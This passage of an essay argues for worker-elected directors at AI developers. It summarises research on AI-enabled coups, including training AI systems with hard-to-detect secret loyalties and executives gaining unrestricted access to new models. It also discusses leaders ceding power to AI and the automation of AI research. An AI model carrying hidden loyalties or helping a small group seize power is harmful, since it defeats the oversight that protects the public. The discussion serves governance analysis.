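Data labellers, who write and rate the examples developers use to train models, are unlikely to own shares and may see a model's worst answers before anyone else does. However, many work for outside firms, often in other countries, and some work for several developers at once. They could reasonably care more about their pay than about a model's release. Elizabeth Warren's bill would have let independent contractors vote, but labellers employed by an outside firm might not have qualified. A developer that expected to lose an election could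 move the work to another firm before the vote.

One compromise would be to give researchers one seat and other employees another, much as German law reserves separate seats for ordinary staff and senior managers. The board would then have researchers' knowledge without letting them speak for the whole workforce.

### Replacing a small ruling group with a larger one

Worker control would spread decisions across a much larger group, though someone worried about concentrated power might object that it only replaces one ruling group with another. Protos pointed out that four founders are enough to settle an ordinary shareholder vote at Anthropic. If the company's employees decided instead, a majority would be about 2,650 people. Thousands of employees would have to argue about a decision that four longtime colleagues could settle in private, and some of them would probably tell a journalist.

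Employees are a larger group than the founders, but they might want much the same things. Anthropic's employees chose to work there, Anthropic chose them, and many of them own its shares. Their political donations also match those of their executives. The public has its own claim to a say, and a few hundred people picked from it at random would probably disagree with the founders about more things than employees would.

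The objection is weaker against a single worker director, who would not rule anyone and would give the board one member the founders had not picked. The objection also does not account for the protection outsiders get when a company's leaders need thousands of people to carry out their plans.

### The dependence argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen if leaders no longer needed human help. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and can fall if enough of them refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of this work instead.

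A small group could then seize power by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to the group's leaders, training a system to have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or keeping the most dangerous AI abilities to itself. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt this, and that such a seizure of power could happen even in an established democracy.

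A chief executive today depends on people in a similar way. The Brookings essay points out that building anything new takes many people, so a small number of committed employees can influence it. Suppose that a secret project to spy on a company's critics needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance is 77%. A real plotter would choose loyal colleagues, which would raise both figures.

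*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers at a developer get unrestricted access to the company's next system, and some of them gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. If something like this happened, a worker director would learn more from a list of who had access to the system than from its public launch date.

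The need for human cooperation could also stop restraining governments and companies even if nobody plots to seize power. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would weaken this restraint, and AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they became a threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation. Employees might see no reason to refuse such work. Hadshar herself has since warned that slower changes, such as rising economic inequality, could be as dangerous as a coup.

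Employees who refuse to do something can slow a leader even when they don't stop the work, because finding replacements takes time and risks publicity. A leader with loyal AI systems would avoid both. Some object that employees were never a reliable check, since Palantir took over Project Maven after Google's staff forced the company out, and many people have obeyed dictators.

Another objection is that a leader who dismissed most of the staff would depend on the AI systems instead. Few people would be left to check whether the systems were loyal, and the leader might end up handing power to them. That risk may be a good reason for a chief executive not to replace the staff, but it would not give employees their influence back.

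Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee would. Davidson and colleagues favour rules against AI systems helping with coups, and audits for secret loyalties. But the people who most need restraint may also control the training. A worker director could ask the board to require its approval for any change to a model's rules on refusing its owners' orders.

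### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI now does part of their research, but most of the figures are the companies' own. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can handle has doubled about every four months, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. Anthropic also said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

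OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

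Such claims warrant caution. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had doubled it by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate how much AI helps them. An early look at respondents' work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

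In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that writing the code for an experiment is easier to automate than deciding what the experiment shows. Companies may therefore need fewer engineers well before they can do without their best researchers.

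If a company needed fewer researchers, those who remained could temporarily have more leverage, because each would supervise more of the work. But the company would also have fewer people to win over. If a hypothetical company needs 1,000 researchers, ending a strike by paying each of them $10 million would cost $10 billion. If it needs only 100, the cost falls to $1 billion, less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September 2026. The other 900 could still go on strike, but this would hardly affect the company.

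An Astral Codex Ten essay warns that automation could start to make AI staff obsolete as soon as next year, and suggests that staff organisations take this up as an early issue. American labour law is more likely to protect a campaign about job losses than one about danger to the public, because job losses affect working conditions much more directly. Colleagues who don't worry about a catastrophe might also join. However, the company could offer staff generous redundancy pay, and they might then stop objecting to the automation.

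### A vote that outlasts leverage

A threat to strike loses its force when the company no longer needs the strikers, but a vote written into the charter does not depend on how useful the voter is, just as citizens keep their vote after they retire. A worker director on a board of seven would still have one vote if AI systems did nine-tenths of the research.

A worker director hears about problems from colleagues, so she would know less if AI systems ran most of the tests and fewer colleagues were there to warn her. She might need direct access to the test records and an outside expert to help her read them.

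A shrinking workforce could also turn the workers' representative into management's candidate. If automation reduced a company from 5,000 employees to 50, the executives would choose which 50 stayed, and therefore who elected the representative. This may be a distant prospect, but AI developers already bring in a lot of revenue with few people. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

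Laws that depend on the number of employees have the same weakness. A German company that used automation to cut its staff to 500 could lose its worker directors altogether. Warren's bill relied on a company's receipts instead, so it would still cover a company with very large receipts and almost no staff.

A charter could let people who lose their jobs to automation keep their votes for, say, five years, though the company would need to exclude those who went to work for competitors. Alternatively, the charter could transfer the right to elect the worker director to another body, such as a public council, if fewer than, say, 500 employees remained.

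The people who control a charter may want to change it later. Anthropic's first draft prospectus had no special share for the founders, and a later amendment added one, according to Legal 500. Such changes are harder once a company has listed. Cloudflare's founders are in court in Delaware because they tried to add similar control seven years after listing. But shareholders have little reason to sue to save an employee's board seat.

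Employees with their own class of stock could ordinarily block such a change in a class vote. But in the company with 50 employees, executives could ask people they had picked themselves to vote the seat away, perhaps in return for a bonus. The charter could prevent this by also requiring the consent of an outside body, such as the public council that would otherwise inherit the seat.
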